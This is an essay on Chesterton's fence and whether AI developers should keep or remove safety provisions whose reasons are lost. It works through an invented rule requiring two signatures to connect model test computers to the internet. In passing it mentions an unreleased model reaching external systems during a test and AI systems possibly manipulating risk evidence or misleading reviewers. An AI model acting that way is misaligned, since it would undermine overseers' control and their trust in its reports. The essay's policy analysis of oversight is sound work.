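# Chesterton's fence and the removal of AI safety provisions whose purpose is no longer known

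## What Chesterton's fence says and how a safety rule loses its reason

Chesterton's fence is the principle that nobody should abolish a rule or an institution before finding out why people set it up. The name comes from an image that the English essayist and Catholic apologist G. K. Chesterton used in 1929. Economists, management writers and Wikipedia editors now cite it for purposes far from his own. The principle applies to companies that build advanced AI, which have written their own safety rules for testing, guarding and releasing their models and often revise them. The staff who revise these rules did not always write the originals. They sometimes find a requirement that seems redundant or overcautious and that no colleague can explain. Whether they may delete it depends partly on how one interprets Chesterton and partly on what happened to the missing reason.

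### The passage and its two readings

In "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in *The Thing* defending the family household, Chesterton (1929) imagines a fence or gate standing across a road. A modern type of reformer sees no use in it and proposes to clear it away, but a more intelligent reformer refuses to let him. The first man must "go away and think", and once he can come back and explain the fence's use, he may get permission to destroy it. Both men are reformers, though people who retell the story tend to cast the second as a conservative.

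Most quotations stop there, but the blog post *On Chesterton's Fence* also includes the next paragraph, where Chesterton argues for the principle. He argues that the fence did not grow in the road and that sleepwalkers or escaped lunatics probably did not build it, so somebody had "some reason for thinking it would be a good thing". Until we know the reason, we cannot judge whether it was sound. If something built by people like ourselves looks meaningless to us, we have very probably missed a whole side of the question.

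Chesterton then says that a reformer who knows how an institution arose, and what it was supposed to do, may be able to say that its purposes were bad, that they have since become bad, or that they are "no longer served". The people he admires in the paragraph are rule-breakers. Joan of Arc had the best claim to go without a skirt because she knew why women wore them. A duchess who wants to play leapfrog may do so once she has worked out which principle or prejudice she would be violating.

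Chesterton's fence can be read as either of two principles. The weaker is a duty to inquire, under which anyone who wants to remove a rule must first look for its purpose. The stronger is a veto, which keeps the rule in place until someone finds its purpose. A reformer who finds the purpose can weigh it under either principle, so the two differ only when a proper search finds nothing.

Popular versions of the principle tend to emphasize the prohibition. The best-known one-line version is that people should never take down a fence without knowing why someone put it up. This is a paraphrase, which the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* traces to a notebook that John F. Kennedy kept in 1945. It omits Chesterton's instruction to go and think, and the permission to remove the fence that may follow. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Zarncke and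 Bloom's *Chesterton's fence* defines the principle as a bar on reforms until someone understands the reasoning behind the present arrangement. Wikipedia's essay on Chesterton's fence, which volunteer editors wrote as advice to one another, opens with the same definition but gives milder practical advice. An editor who wants to delete a page or change a policy should "research its history first", and may then argue that the problem it addressed has gone away.

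Chesterton's wording supports a veto on removing the fence while its use is unknown. The second reformer "certainly won't" let the first clear it away while he sees no use in it, and later in the essay Chesterton writes of people who cannot see the use of the family that "they had much better preserve it". But his argument shows only that a reformer who has not looked for a use is guessing, and probably guessing badly. It does not follow that a reformer who has looked hard and found none must leave the fence standing forever. Chesterton never considers that case, and he seems to assume that anyone who goes away and thinks will come back with an answer.

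A Japanese blog post, *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected*, gives an example in which nobody can ever learn the reason. An old woman who likes pink paints a road pink without permission and dies without telling anyone why. It would be absurd to conclude that the town must keep the road pink forever. The post accepts Chesterton's claim that we cannot judge a reason we do not know, but argues that "do not remove the fence" does not follow from it.

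That objection seems right. Chesterton's supporting claims are about likelihood. He says it is "highly improbable" that lunatics built the fence, and "extremely probable" that we have overlooked something. These claims put the burden on whoever wants the fence down, and a heavy burden may be fair, but other considerations can in principle outweigh a probability. Chesterton also had little patience with keeping things for their own sake. The essay *G.K. Chesterton* quotes his 1924 remark that the business of conservatives is "to prevent mistakes from being corrected". So the fence passage supports a duty to inquire and a veto against people who have not yet inquired. A veto that outlasts an honest search would need a further argument, for example about how much harm a wrong removal could do.

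### Safety frameworks and who can change them

At AI companies, the most visible fences are in safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December and rewrote it in April 2025.

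Both documents use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two. A model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" threshold could open unprecedented ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model that the company placed at Critical. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, even in a wide range of strongly defended systems and without a human directing each stage.

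A safety provision is a single requirement in a developer's safety rules. Provisions come in several kinds, and they ask quite different things of the staff who live with them:

- A condition for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the requirement for safeguards extends to the period when the model is still in development.
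- A test. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans systematic assessments of how Claude tends to behave, as one of its measures for models that could automate AI research.
- A security measure. Anthropic also intends to keep central logs of all its critical development work and to have AI search them for threats, including misconduct by its own employees.
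- A sign-off. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes one that applies when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, roughly the danger its own model adds to what already exists. The board of directors must then give its approval, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board.

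Besides its published framework, a company has internal safety procedures, such as checklists, access rules and approvals for particular kinds of experiment. Outsiders rarely see these. The reasons for them are probably easier to lose than the reasons for published rules, because nobody had to defend the procedures in public when they were introduced.

The developer can change nearly all of this. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and the policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic has committed to logging further changes on a web page and in a changelog. At OpenAI, an internal committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decisions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI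 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on another version in August 2026.

The law does impose some duties on developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its policy. Much of a safety framework is therefore voluntary, and the company can change it.

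In Chesterton's story, one man wants to remove the fence and another has the power to stop him. An AI developer may hold both roles. The blog post *A Problem with Chesterton's Fence* (2017) raises a related difficulty in politics, where the defender of an old institution often cannot block changes and can only argue before an undecided audience. If the defender has no explanation ready, the challenger assumes that none exists.

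### How the reason goes missing

The rationale of a provision is the reason a developer adopted it, including both the harm the drafters wanted to prevent and how the provision was supposed to prevent it. A note that a rule is "for security" specifies neither, so a later reader has nothing to check.

Some safety policies state the reasons for their provisions. Anthropic's policy asks for very high standards of evidence once AI systems can automate research, because by then AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and might be capable of manipulating the evidence. An editor reviewing that provision in three years can check whether AI systems do produce the analysis, and whether anyone has found a better way to catch tampering. Safety cases would extend this practice of writing down reasons. They are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk,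 and other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases.

A rationale missing from a rule may also be recoverable from an incident report, meeting minutes, comments on an old draft, or an engineer who has moved to another company. The reason can be lost without carelessness. When a team writes a rule the week after a scare, everyone knows what it is for, and writing the reason down feels like wasted effort. Then people leave, and a later editor copies the requirement into a new document without the discussion around it. A changelog may not preserve the reason either, since it can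 record when a requirement was added without explaining why.

Asking around can also turn up a false reason. A commenter on *A Problem with Chesterton's Fence* retells two stories from the etiquette columnist Miss Manners. In one, a Western host drinks from a finger bowl to spare embarrassment to an Eastern guest who has just done so. In the other, an Eastern host washes his fingers in a bowl of scented tea to match a Western guest. Anyone who learned the purpose of the bowl by watching those dinners would confidently give the wrong explanation. A recovered rationale therefore needs more support than a long-serving colleague's belief that it is plausible.

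Some rationales cannot be recovered, because the people who knew them have died or forgotten and the records no longer exist. The pink road is a pure example. The 2017 post adds a variant in which a practice developed over generations because it worked, and nobody ever put the reason into words. That variant weakens Chesterton's premise, since such a practice can exist without any particular person having had a particular reason for it.

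It probably matters little for AI developers. The same post contrasts customs that grew over time with institutions that people designed, such as the American government, whose design the Federalist Papers explain. Safety frameworks are designed institutions in this sense. Identifiable people drafted them, the earliest only in 2023, and most of the drafters must still be reachable even if they have changed employers. A "lost rationale" is one that current staff do not know, whether or not a search could recover it. At a company this young, most lost rationales ought to be recoverable.

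Finding the reason can lead to removal. Another comment under the 2017 post mentions a soldier whose role in an artillery battery nobody could explain. The role had originally been to hold the horses. While nobody knew this, he might have been doing something important. Once someone found the reason, it was clear that the role no longer served its purpose, and even a strict believer in the veto could reassign him.

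### An invented example: the two-signature rule

In an invented example, an AI laboratory runs unreleased models on test computers that it keeps cut off from the internet. An internal rule requires two people to sign before anyone connects those computers to the internet. The signatories have refused none of the 150 requests staff have made. No current employee knows why the rule was made. An engineer who is tired of waiting for signatures proposes deleting it.

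The setting is realistic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists containing models in sandboxed (isolated) environments among the company's protections during research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was tightening its sandboxing, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. An engineer at the invented laboratory could easily guess at a purpose for the two signatures, but would not know the drafters' actual reason. The drafters may have feared a model getting out, an outsider getting in, an employee acting alone, or a large bill for network traffic, and a replacement that dealt with one of these could leave the others unaddressed.

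The rule's rationale is lost, and nobody knows yet whether it is recoverable, because nobody has looked. The duty to inquire requires the engineer to search the old tickets and incident reports and write to the people who ran the test environment when the rule was introduced. If the engineer finds nothing, the laboratory may decide on whatever other evidence it has, including the 150 approvals. Under the veto, the laboratory would have to keep collecting two signatures even after a failed search.

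## The case for keeping a rule until its purpose is understood

Edmund Burke and Friedrich Hayek, the two best-known defenders of unexplained rules, both thought a rule can be worth keeping even if nobody alive can explain what it does. If a laboratory kept requiring two signatures after failing to find out why the rule existed, the engineer who proposed deleting the rule would think it foolish, but Burke and Hayek might have been more patient.

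### Burke and Hayek on unexplained rules

Edmund Burke, a member of the House of Commons, wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) against the attempt to rebuild the French state from first principles. He argues that governing takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime. The effects of a political arrangement may appear slowly, and one that does harm at first may do good later. A country's prosperity can also depend on "obscure and almost latent causes" that initially look trivial. Burke concludes that people should use "infinite caution" in pulling down an institution that has served society tolerably well for ages.

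Burke did not want people to each rely on their "own private stock of reason", because he suspected that each person's stock was small. He thought they would do better to draw on what nations had accumulated over centuries. The "prejudice" he defends is inherited opinion that people hold without working it out afresh. He says thoughtful people look for the "latent wisdom" in a prejudice and, if they find it, keep the prejudice along with the reason, because a habit is ready in an emergency when an argument may not be. Chesterton's reformer may get permission to destroy the fence after finding its use, whereas someone who finds the reason for a prejudice on Burke's terms has one more ground for keeping it. Burke adds that people who look for latent wisdom "seldom fail" to find it, which he means as reassurance but which is also a reason to distrust what they find.

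In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek went further, arguing that many of the rules people live by never had a purpose in anyone's mind. On his account, groups happen to adopt different practices, and some practices make a group more successful. That group then grows, displaces others or attracts imitators, so the practice spreads even if nobody ever knows why it helped. The surviving rules reflect generations of experience that nobody can fully state. Hayek used the term "constructivist rationalism" for the opposing view that people should reject any rule they cannot justify by explicit reasoning.

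Chesterton's argument assumes that whoever built the fence had a reason. Burke is less sure of this. He first credits the English habit of treating liberties as an inheritance to "profound reflection", then corrects himself and calls it "wisdom without reflection, and above it". Hayek argues that a rule can be useful even if nobody designed it. If he is right about a particular rule, a search for its author's reason will fail however useful the rule is, so the failure is only weak evidence against the rule. Keeping a rule after an honest search has found no reason for it requires a further argument of this kind.

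Neither Burke nor Hayek opposed change as such. Burke thought that the idea of inheritance secured what a country had without "at all excluding a principle of improvement", and Hayek denied that tradition was sacred. Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, distinguishes Burke's position from status quo bias, the preference for whatever exists now. Bushnell argues that our institutions store experience we can use, because people with needs broadly like ours made them while dealing with the same world. That is a reason to consult an old rule before changing it, whether or not we like it.

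Burke and Hayek wrote about whole societies. Four narrower arguments for keeping an unexplained rule could also apply to a company, and the invented laboratory's two-signature rule is a fair test of each.

### A rule is evidence of a problem

Somebody at the laboratory had to draft the two-signature requirement, persuade a manager to adopt it, and put up with complaints from the colleagues it slowed down. People seldom go to that trouble without a reason, so the rule's existence is evidence that there was a problem. That problem probably still exists unless something has since removed it.

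A rule is stronger evidence of a danger if people rarely write such rules when there is no danger. Suppose that the engineer, before hearing of the rule, would have put the chance of a serious danger on the test network at 25%, and that a two-signature rule is adopted by 60% of laboratories with such a danger and 20% of those without it. Learning that the rule exists should then raise the engineer's estimate to 50%. But if half of the laboratories without the danger adopt the rule because they copy one another, the estimate should rise only to about 29%. These numbers are made up, but they show why a rule's origin matters.

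The argument for keeping a rule until its purpose is understood is weak when a developer copied the rule from a competitor or wrote it in a hurry for publicity. A published safety framework can reassure customers, regulators and prospective employees even if some of its requirements do nothing. If staff drafted a requirement in the week before a summit, they may have done so only to have something to announce.

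An AI company's internal safety procedures are better evidence of a real problem than its public ones. Outsiders rarely see internal procedures, so few are written to make the company look responsible, and a company in a commercial race has good reason not to slow down its own researchers. A manager who fears blame can still write a pointless procedure. The reasons for internal procedures are also easier to lose, so the provisions most likely to puzzle a later employee may be the best evidence of a problem.

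At most, the argument shows that somebody believed there was a problem. People who wrote safety rules in 2023 were partly guessing about models that did not exist yet, and some of their guesses were presumably wrong.

### What a newcomer is in a position to see

The engineer's failure to see a use for the second signature counts against the rule only to the extent that the engineer would have seen a use if there had been one. To be confident of that, the engineer would have to know how models behave with network access, how outsiders attack AI laboratories, and what the laboratory's own employees have tried in the past, and few people know all three. Hayek makes the point about organisations as well as societies, arguing that whoever runs an organisation has to rely on its members using knowledge that the person in charge lacks.

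Companies also tend to pass on rules without the stories behind them. Levitt and March (1988) observe that organisational routines make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who did not live through the events. Someone who joins the laboratory this year sees the two-signature rule as a form on a screen, with no record of the incident that led to it, if there was one.

A newcomer can also mistake the useful part of a rule for a drawback. Farnam Street's essay *Chesterton's Fence* borrows the example of the peacock's tail from the writer Rory Sutherland. The tail signals health because it is wasteful, so a lighter and more practical one would no longer work as a signal to peahens. The delay that annoys the engineer could likewise be what the drafters wanted, since someone whose request has to wait until the afternoon has time to reconsider it.

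This argument is strongest before anyone has looked for the rule's purpose, and it weakens as the search goes on. If the engineer searches properly and finds no use for the rule, that is some evidence that it has none. The argument supports a duty to investigate before removing a rule, but it gives little support to a veto on removal.

The argument also assumes that earlier people knew at least as much as later ones. Burke assumed this about morality, where he thought that "no discoveries are to be made". In AI safety, people make discoveries all the time, and an engineer in 2026 has seen models do things that the people drafting rules in 2023 could only imagine. This newer knowledge may show that a precaution was pointless, but it can also favour keeping one. Models have become much better at breaking into computer systems, so a restriction on internet access that seemed excessive three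 years ago may now be modest.

### Why a clean record proves little

The engineer's best piece of evidence is that the signatories have approved all 150 requests, but they would have done so whether the rule works or is useless. If it works, staff drop reckless requests or fix them before submitting because they know that two colleagues will read each one, so the signatories see only sensible requests and approve them all. The signatories would also approve every request if the rule were useless because nobody at the laboratory was ever going to make a reckless one.

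Hayek gives a more general reason to expect such records. People often know that a kind of action tends to do harm but cannot tell in advance which instances will. They can then prevent the harm only by restricting every action of that kind, so anyone living under a good general rule should expect it to apply mostly to actions that would have been harmless.

The case for keeping a rule is strongest when the harm it may prevent is rare and severe, because the first event to show what the rule was for might be the disaster itself. If a model would misuse an open connection only once in several thousand sessions, a laboratory that requires a second signature to open one could go for years without an incident, with or without that requirement.

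But the same reasoning would justify keeping a horseshoe nailed over the laboratory door. Useless and useful rules can both have spotless records, so the argument shows only that the engineer shouldn't count the record against the rule. It is not evidence that the rule works. A rule's harms can also be as hard to see as its benefits. Hayek mostly used the argument from ignorance against new restrictions, because people rarely find out what they lose when a restriction prevents actions that nobody foresaw. If requiring two signatures discourages reckless requests, it probably discourages some good experiments too, and the records don't show those either.

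Other evidence might help show which of the two explanations is right. The laboratory could look at requests that staff withdrew or rewrote, or at a similar team that needs only one signature. It could also submit a deliberately reckless request, on a machine where approval would do no harm, and see whether either signatory objects. If both sign, the rule is not providing the review people think it does, although it may still deter employees who do not know how little the signatories read.

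Some provisions, such as tests, logs and monitoring, are a source of evidence. The Farnam Street essay also quotes a passage from *Heretics* in which Chesterton imagines a crowd pulling down a lamp-post while a monk tries to start a discussion about the value of light. Some of the crowd want electric light, some want the old iron, and some want darkness for their crimes. They eventually agree with the monk that they should have discussed it first, but now they have to do so in the dark. Removing a source of evidence can leave a developer in a similar position. If it stops testing for a dangerous ability, it will have no results showing when the ability appears. The case for keeping such a provision is stronger than for most, because removing it also removes a way of finding out that the removal was a mistake.

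### Safeguards that depend on one another

The last argument is that people have built around the rule since it was made. Hayek holds that a rule's effects depend on which other rules people follow, so a critic can judge it only as part of a working system. People can "tinker with parts of a given whole", but they have to take most of it as given while they do.

Suppose that another team at the laboratory set up monitoring for the test network a few months after the two-signature rule came in. The team knew that no connection could open unless two people agreed to it, so it arranged for alerts to reach staff only during working hours. The security staff got used to checking the signature log to see who had been connected when something odd happened. Neither group wrote down that it relied on the rule, because both took the rule for granted.

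Suppose the engineer finds an old email showing that the drafters wanted only to limit the bill for network traffic, and the laboratory has since moved to a flat rate. The rule now meets Chesterton's condition for removal. But deleting it would let one person open a connection at night with nobody watching. Burke saw something similar in old institutions, which often achieve their ends by means that do not match "what we may fancy was the original scheme". A rule can acquire uses its drafters never thought of, and finding the original reason will not reveal them.

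For AI developers, this seems the best of the four arguments. They commonly rely on several imperfect safeguards, such as isolated computers, access controls, monitoring and sign-offs, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The people who design each safeguard have to make assumptions about the others. The argument holds even when the people who wrote a rule were mistaken, or when their reason is known and obsolete.

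Besides asking why the drafters made the rule, the engineer should ask the owners of neighbouring safeguards what they would change if it disappeared. At a company of moderate size that might take a week. Burke's advice on reform would help with dependencies that nobody thinks to mention. He wanted change to go slowly enough that "the effect of each step is watched" and each step could inform the next. The laboratory could drop the second signature for a few low-risk machines and see what breaks. A trial like that will catch an alert that stops working or a missing log that someone needs. It is unlikely to catch a dependency that matters only in a rare emergency, so the argument for leaving the rule alone still largely holds for dependencies of that kind.

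If a developer copied a rule into its documents but never put it into practice, deleting the rule doesn't change how people work. But another team may have read the document and assumed that somebody was following the rule. In that case, the gap in protection already exists, and the proposal to delete the rule may reveal it.

### Whether young rules earn the same presumption

Hayek's account of selection would be the strongest justification for keeping a rule indefinitely after a thorough search has found no reason for it, because it explains how a rule could be valuable even if there is no reason to find. But selection is evidence for a rule only if many groups follow different rules for long enough to see results, and those results affect which groups survive or which rules others copy. Developers' safety frameworks barely meet these conditions. The earliest date from 2023, and only a small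 number of companies have them. Competition among those companies rewards capable models and quick releases. If it selects among safety provisions at all, it probably favours those that burden companies least, so a provision may have lasted three years because it never constrained anyone.

A requirement's survival through revisions is slightly better evidence. A requirement that had been in Anthropic's policy since the start would have survived every later revision, but that counts for very little unless the editors reconsidered it each time instead of copying it from one version to the next.

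Even centuries of selection might not protect against the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address. Hayek compares the evolution of rules to biological evolution, in which a species may benefit more from avoiding a frequent minor injury than a rare lethal one. He concludes that evolved rules may prevent frequent small disturbances of the social order "but not rare causes of its total disruption". People have to guard against rare catastrophes largely by thinking about them in advance, as the drafters of safety frameworks tried to do.

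Hayek also distinguishes the rules of an organisation, such as a company, from those of a society. An organisation's rules serve known purposes set by the people in charge, and members have to interpret the rules in the light of those purposes. On this view, an organisational rule whose purpose nobody knows no longer fully works. Suppose an employee at the laboratory wants to connect a test computer to a phone with internet access. The two-signature rule clearly should apply if its drafters were worried about a model getting out, but perhaps not if they were worried about the bill for network traffic. Hayek accepts that large and complex organisations must leave a good deal to rules, because no manager knows enough to direct everything by command, but those rules still serve the tasks the organisation has assigned.

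Burke's argument doesn't support keeping a young rule either. He says old institutions "are tried by their effects", and if the country is doing well he is willing to "presume the rest". In a new system made from theory, people expect every contrivance to show "on the face of it" that it serves its end. A provision from 2024 with no stated reason fails that test. The Farnam Street essay quotes an even harsher estimate from the historians Will and Ariel Durant, who thought that at least ninety-nine of every hundred new ideas would probably be worse than the traditional responses they were meant to replace. The Durants meant this as a warning to reformers, but it also applies to the typical AI safety provision, which was itself a new idea three years ago.

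The presumption that Burke and Hayek gave to old rules therefore does not extend to recent ones. Chesterton and the four arguments above support a weaker presumption for recent rules, since none of them depends on a rule being old. Being recent strengthens the case for keeping a rule in one respect, because the rule has had less time to outlive its purpose than the post of the artillery soldier who once held the horses. But the presumption should be easier to overcome, because the engineer can still ask most of the drafters what the rule was for.

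A rule that is new to a laboratory may have a long history elsewhere. Levitt and March list imitation, professional training and the movement of staff between organisations among the ways that routines spread. The two-signature rule may have come with a security engineer who used to work at a bank, where sensitive operations have long required two people. If the rule was copied, it is weaker evidence that this laboratory had a problem itself, but it may bring in experience that the laboratory has had no time to gain. How much of that experience carries over depends on how similar the circumstances are, as Hayek says of rules in general. Banks have learned that a second signature hinders a dishonest employee, but they have much less experience with an AI model that might mislead both of the people signing.

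## The case for removing rules that nobody can explain

If the engineer's search finds nothing, the two-signature rule stays in force under the veto reading. It will probably still be in force in ten years, because the people who might have explained it will only get harder to reach.

### How a forgotten rule becomes permanent

The laboratory might have two other rules, both useless today. One requires staff to book test computers a day ahead, and its drafters noted that the laboratory owned only four. It now owns 400, so anyone can see that the rule is no longer needed and delete it. The other requires staff to rename every log file on Fridays, and its drafters wrote nothing down. The veto protects only the Friday rule, though the only relevant difference between the two is that the Friday rule's drafters kept worse records.

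This effect builds up over time. Suppose the laboratory starts with 80 rules whose reasons are on record and 20 whose reasons are lost, and each annual review deletes a quarter of the explained rules as obsolete. After four reviews, about 25 explained rules remain, and the 20 unexplained ones make up 44% of the rule book. The figures are invented, but the share of unexplained rules will tend to grow in any organisation that reviews only the rules it understands. Managers who want to keep a rule also have an incentive not to record the reason for it.

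Chesterton's wording requires a reformer to say that he does "see the use" of the fence before he may remove it. Taken literally, this means an honest reformer could never remove a fence that never had a use. The principle would then protect a pointless rule more firmly than one with a sensible but weak reason, which a reformer could state and then outweigh.

Defenders of the principle can reply that the reformer only has to learn how the rule arose, even if the answer is that a manager misread a contract or copied the rule from a competitor without thinking. Chesterton's next paragraph supports this reply, since he lets a reformer conclude that an institution's purposes were bad all along. On this version of the principle, a reformer can remove a useless rule once its history is known.

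The reply works only if both sides accept unflattering explanations of why a rule exists. Anyone can say "somebody made a mistake" about a rule they dislike, so a defender has some reason to be suspicious, particularly if several people had to approve the rule. But a defender who rejects every such explanation as uncharitable, and keeps sending the engineer back for a better one, regains the power to veto the rule's removal.

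The reply also leaves open what to do when no history survives and the engineer can only guess at the rule's purpose. Chesterton offers no standard between accepting a plausible guess and requiring the true history. If a guess is enough, the principle protects almost nothing, because anyone with some imagination can quickly come up with one. Requiring the true history would make the rule permanent again.

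### Safety clutter

Another approach is to ask what a rule does now, whatever its origin. The safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Sidney Dekker did this in a 2018 paper on what they called safety clutter. They defined it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer (quoted in Lim, Lingard and colleagues, *Decluttering Safety*, 2025). Rae and Provan later distinguished "safety work", the activities by which an organisation manages and demonstrates safety, from "the safety of work", which means preventing harm on the job. In these terms, clutter is safety work that no longer helps to prevent harm.

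The 2018 paper identifies three ways clutter forms, including over-specification and duplication. Over-specification gives people more detail than they can use. A union representative told Lim and colleagues about a 32-page statement of how to do a job safely, and said it was hard to remember anything after the first four or five pages. Duplication makes people do the same safety task twice in different forms. An employers' representative in the same research described companies that knew nobody was reading these long statements, and so added a short risk-assessment card covering the same hazards but kept the statements.

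Generalizing a requirement extends it to places where the danger it addresses does not exist. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety reports in *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) that construction companies often responded to serious accidents with blanket requirements that applied well beyond the original context.

A single mistake could leave an AI laboratory with rules that are too long, redundant and too broad. After an employee connects the wrong computer to the internet, the laboratory writes a 12-page connection procedure. Nobody reads it, so a manager adds a checklist that repeats the main points. Then, for simplicity, somebody applies both documents to every computer in the building, including those that never run a model.

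Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a research fellow at Griffith University in Australia, explained in a 2019 article carried by myosh, a safety software company, why clutter accumulates. Organisations find it easier to add safety work than to remove it, and have far more occasions to add it, such as accident investigations. In every organisation his group studied, managers could add an activity without showing that it worked, but needed strong evidence to remove one. Shire calls the result a "ratchet effect". He adds that even attempts to simplify safety rules tend to make them too general, which creates more clutter.

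Fear also keeps unneeded rules in place. *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020) describes how anyone who questions a safety form risks looking as if they do not care about safety. Colleagues may also warn that everyone will go to jail if an accident happens after the form is removed. At one company Provan describes, drivers had to fill in a form with their route and planned breaks. The company later installed live tracking in every vehicle, monitored around the clock by an operations centre, but the drivers kept filling in the form. When Provan asked why, staff first said they needed to know where people were going, then conceded that they probably did not need the form any more. Staff would have reached the same conclusion without him if anyone at the company had felt a duty to ask what the form was for.

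The ratchet weakens the argument that a rule's existence is evidence of a danger, because making a rule after a frightening incident may be easier than refusing to make one. If laboratories that face no serious danger adopt such rules after a scare nearly as often as laboratories that face one, finding the rule should barely change the engineer's estimate of how likely the danger is.

### What a useless rule costs

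Provan opposes keeping a useless rule in case it occasionally helps, mainly because people have limited attention. Some companies that required permits for high-risk jobs decided to require them for every job. Workers then had five or ten times as many permits to fill in, became very quick at it, and stopped treating the high-risk jobs differently.

At a mining site, managers told Provan that their risk-assessment cards worked well because workers filled out hundreds every day. He and the managers went through about 8,000 cards from one month and found two that identified a hazard. One worker had written both, on consecutive days, to report the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken and the job was urgent, so the worker did the job and went back to ticking the boxes.

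These cards are stronger evidence of a useless rule than the laboratory's 150 approved requests, which deterrence could explain. The cards exist to record hazards, and workers on a mine presumably meet hazards more than twice a month. Filling in a card could still help if it makes a team stop and talk, and Provan says some teams use the cards that way. Others fill in the whole week's cards on a Sunday afternoon, leaving only the date and time to add later. Safety researchers call this surface compliance, meaning people satisfy a requirement on paper without doing what it was for.

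Pointless rules waste time, and they may also make workers take useful rules less seriously. Provan thinks workers who have met many pointless requirements come to assume that nothing done in the name of safety helps.

If two signatories at the invented laboratory each spend 15 minutes on every one of 150 requests, they use 75 hours that they could have spent reading security logs. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described real drawbacks of safety requirements there. The second signature might even reduce safety, because each signatory may assume that the other has read the request properly, while the requester believes that two people have checked it. A single signatory who knew that nobody else would check the request might read it more carefully.

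Provan goes further and says that clutter makes organisations less safe overall. The evidence for that is thin. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the Australian construction industry and found no consensus on what counts as clutter. They also warn that the effects of removing it are untested and that companies could remove real protection. However, the Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity through safety decluttering* reports that a project at one water utility improved productivity and communication about safety.

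Provan suggests finding clutter by asking what a practice contributes to safety, how anyone knows that it works, and whether everyone involved agrees, especially the workers it is supposed to protect. An organisation can ask these questions without knowing who introduced the practice, so the laboratory can still use them after a failed search.

However, these tests suit hazards that people meet often. A miner can say from experience whether a card helps. If the second signature guards against something that has never happened at the laboratory, the staff could all agree that the signature is useless and still be wrong.

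### When the reason is an argument for repeal

Sometimes people discover why a rule was made, and the reason counts against keeping it. Kevin Corcoran made this argument about economic regulation in a December 2022 post for Econlib, an economics website. He draws on public choice theory, which uses economics to study political decisions and the interests of the people who make them. According to Corcoran, public choice economists have found that most economic regulation exists because lobbyists wanted special protection at the public's expense. He argues that critics who rely on this research have already done the thinking Chesterton demanded, and that anyone who answers them by invoking Chesterton's fence is "a step behind in the discussion".

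Corcoran also cites research on the effects of regulation. The economist Ronald Coase, who won a Nobel prize and edited *The Journal of Law and Economics*, recalled that almost all the studies of regulation it published found bad results, such as higher prices. Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution thought that environmental protections had probably done more good than harm, but that other economic regulation had not. AI safety provisions seem closer to environmental protections than to economic regulation such as agricultural price supports, because much of the harm they aim to prevent would fall on people outside the company.

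The engineer might similarly find an old email in which the head of security argued for a second signature, which only the security team could give, because it would justify hiring two more people. The engineer would then know why the rule exists, and the rule would no longer be good evidence that anyone had seen a danger. But the rule could still be useful, because a second reader may catch a reckless request even if the rule was made to justify hiring.

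One of Corcoran's readers objected that whatever distorts the making of rules would also distort their repeal. Corcoran accepted that much of what politicians call deregulation replaces old rules with new ones that favour other special interests. Another reader pointed out that selfish people sometimes benefit the public. In the early nineteenth century, Thomas Gibbons and Cornelius Vanderbilt tried to make money by breaking a steamship monopoly that New York State had granted, and the resulting Supreme Court case opened up commerce between the states. Knowing who wants a rule kept or removed is therefore useful, but it does not settle whether the rule should stay.

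For AI developers, public choice theory may support keeping rules more than removing them. In Corcoran's cases, a small group benefits from a regulation and the public pays. When a developer drops a safety provision, it can release its product sooner, while the public bears much of the added risk. On this theory, we should expect a developer to have too few safety provisions and be suspicious when it says that one is redundant. Corcoran's argument fits better when a large developer lobbies for a testing requirement that its smaller competitors cannot afford.

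### The reversal test

People may also defend a rule simply because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, illustrate this status quo bias with a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Customers with the unreliable service were almost as attached to theirs, and only 5.8% of them wanted the reliable service at its higher price.

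Bostrom and Ord's test for this bias applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse. They should then consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would also make things worse, they need to explain why no change would be an improvement. A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, meaning values from which a small move in either direction does harm, so it would be surprising if the present value were one of them.

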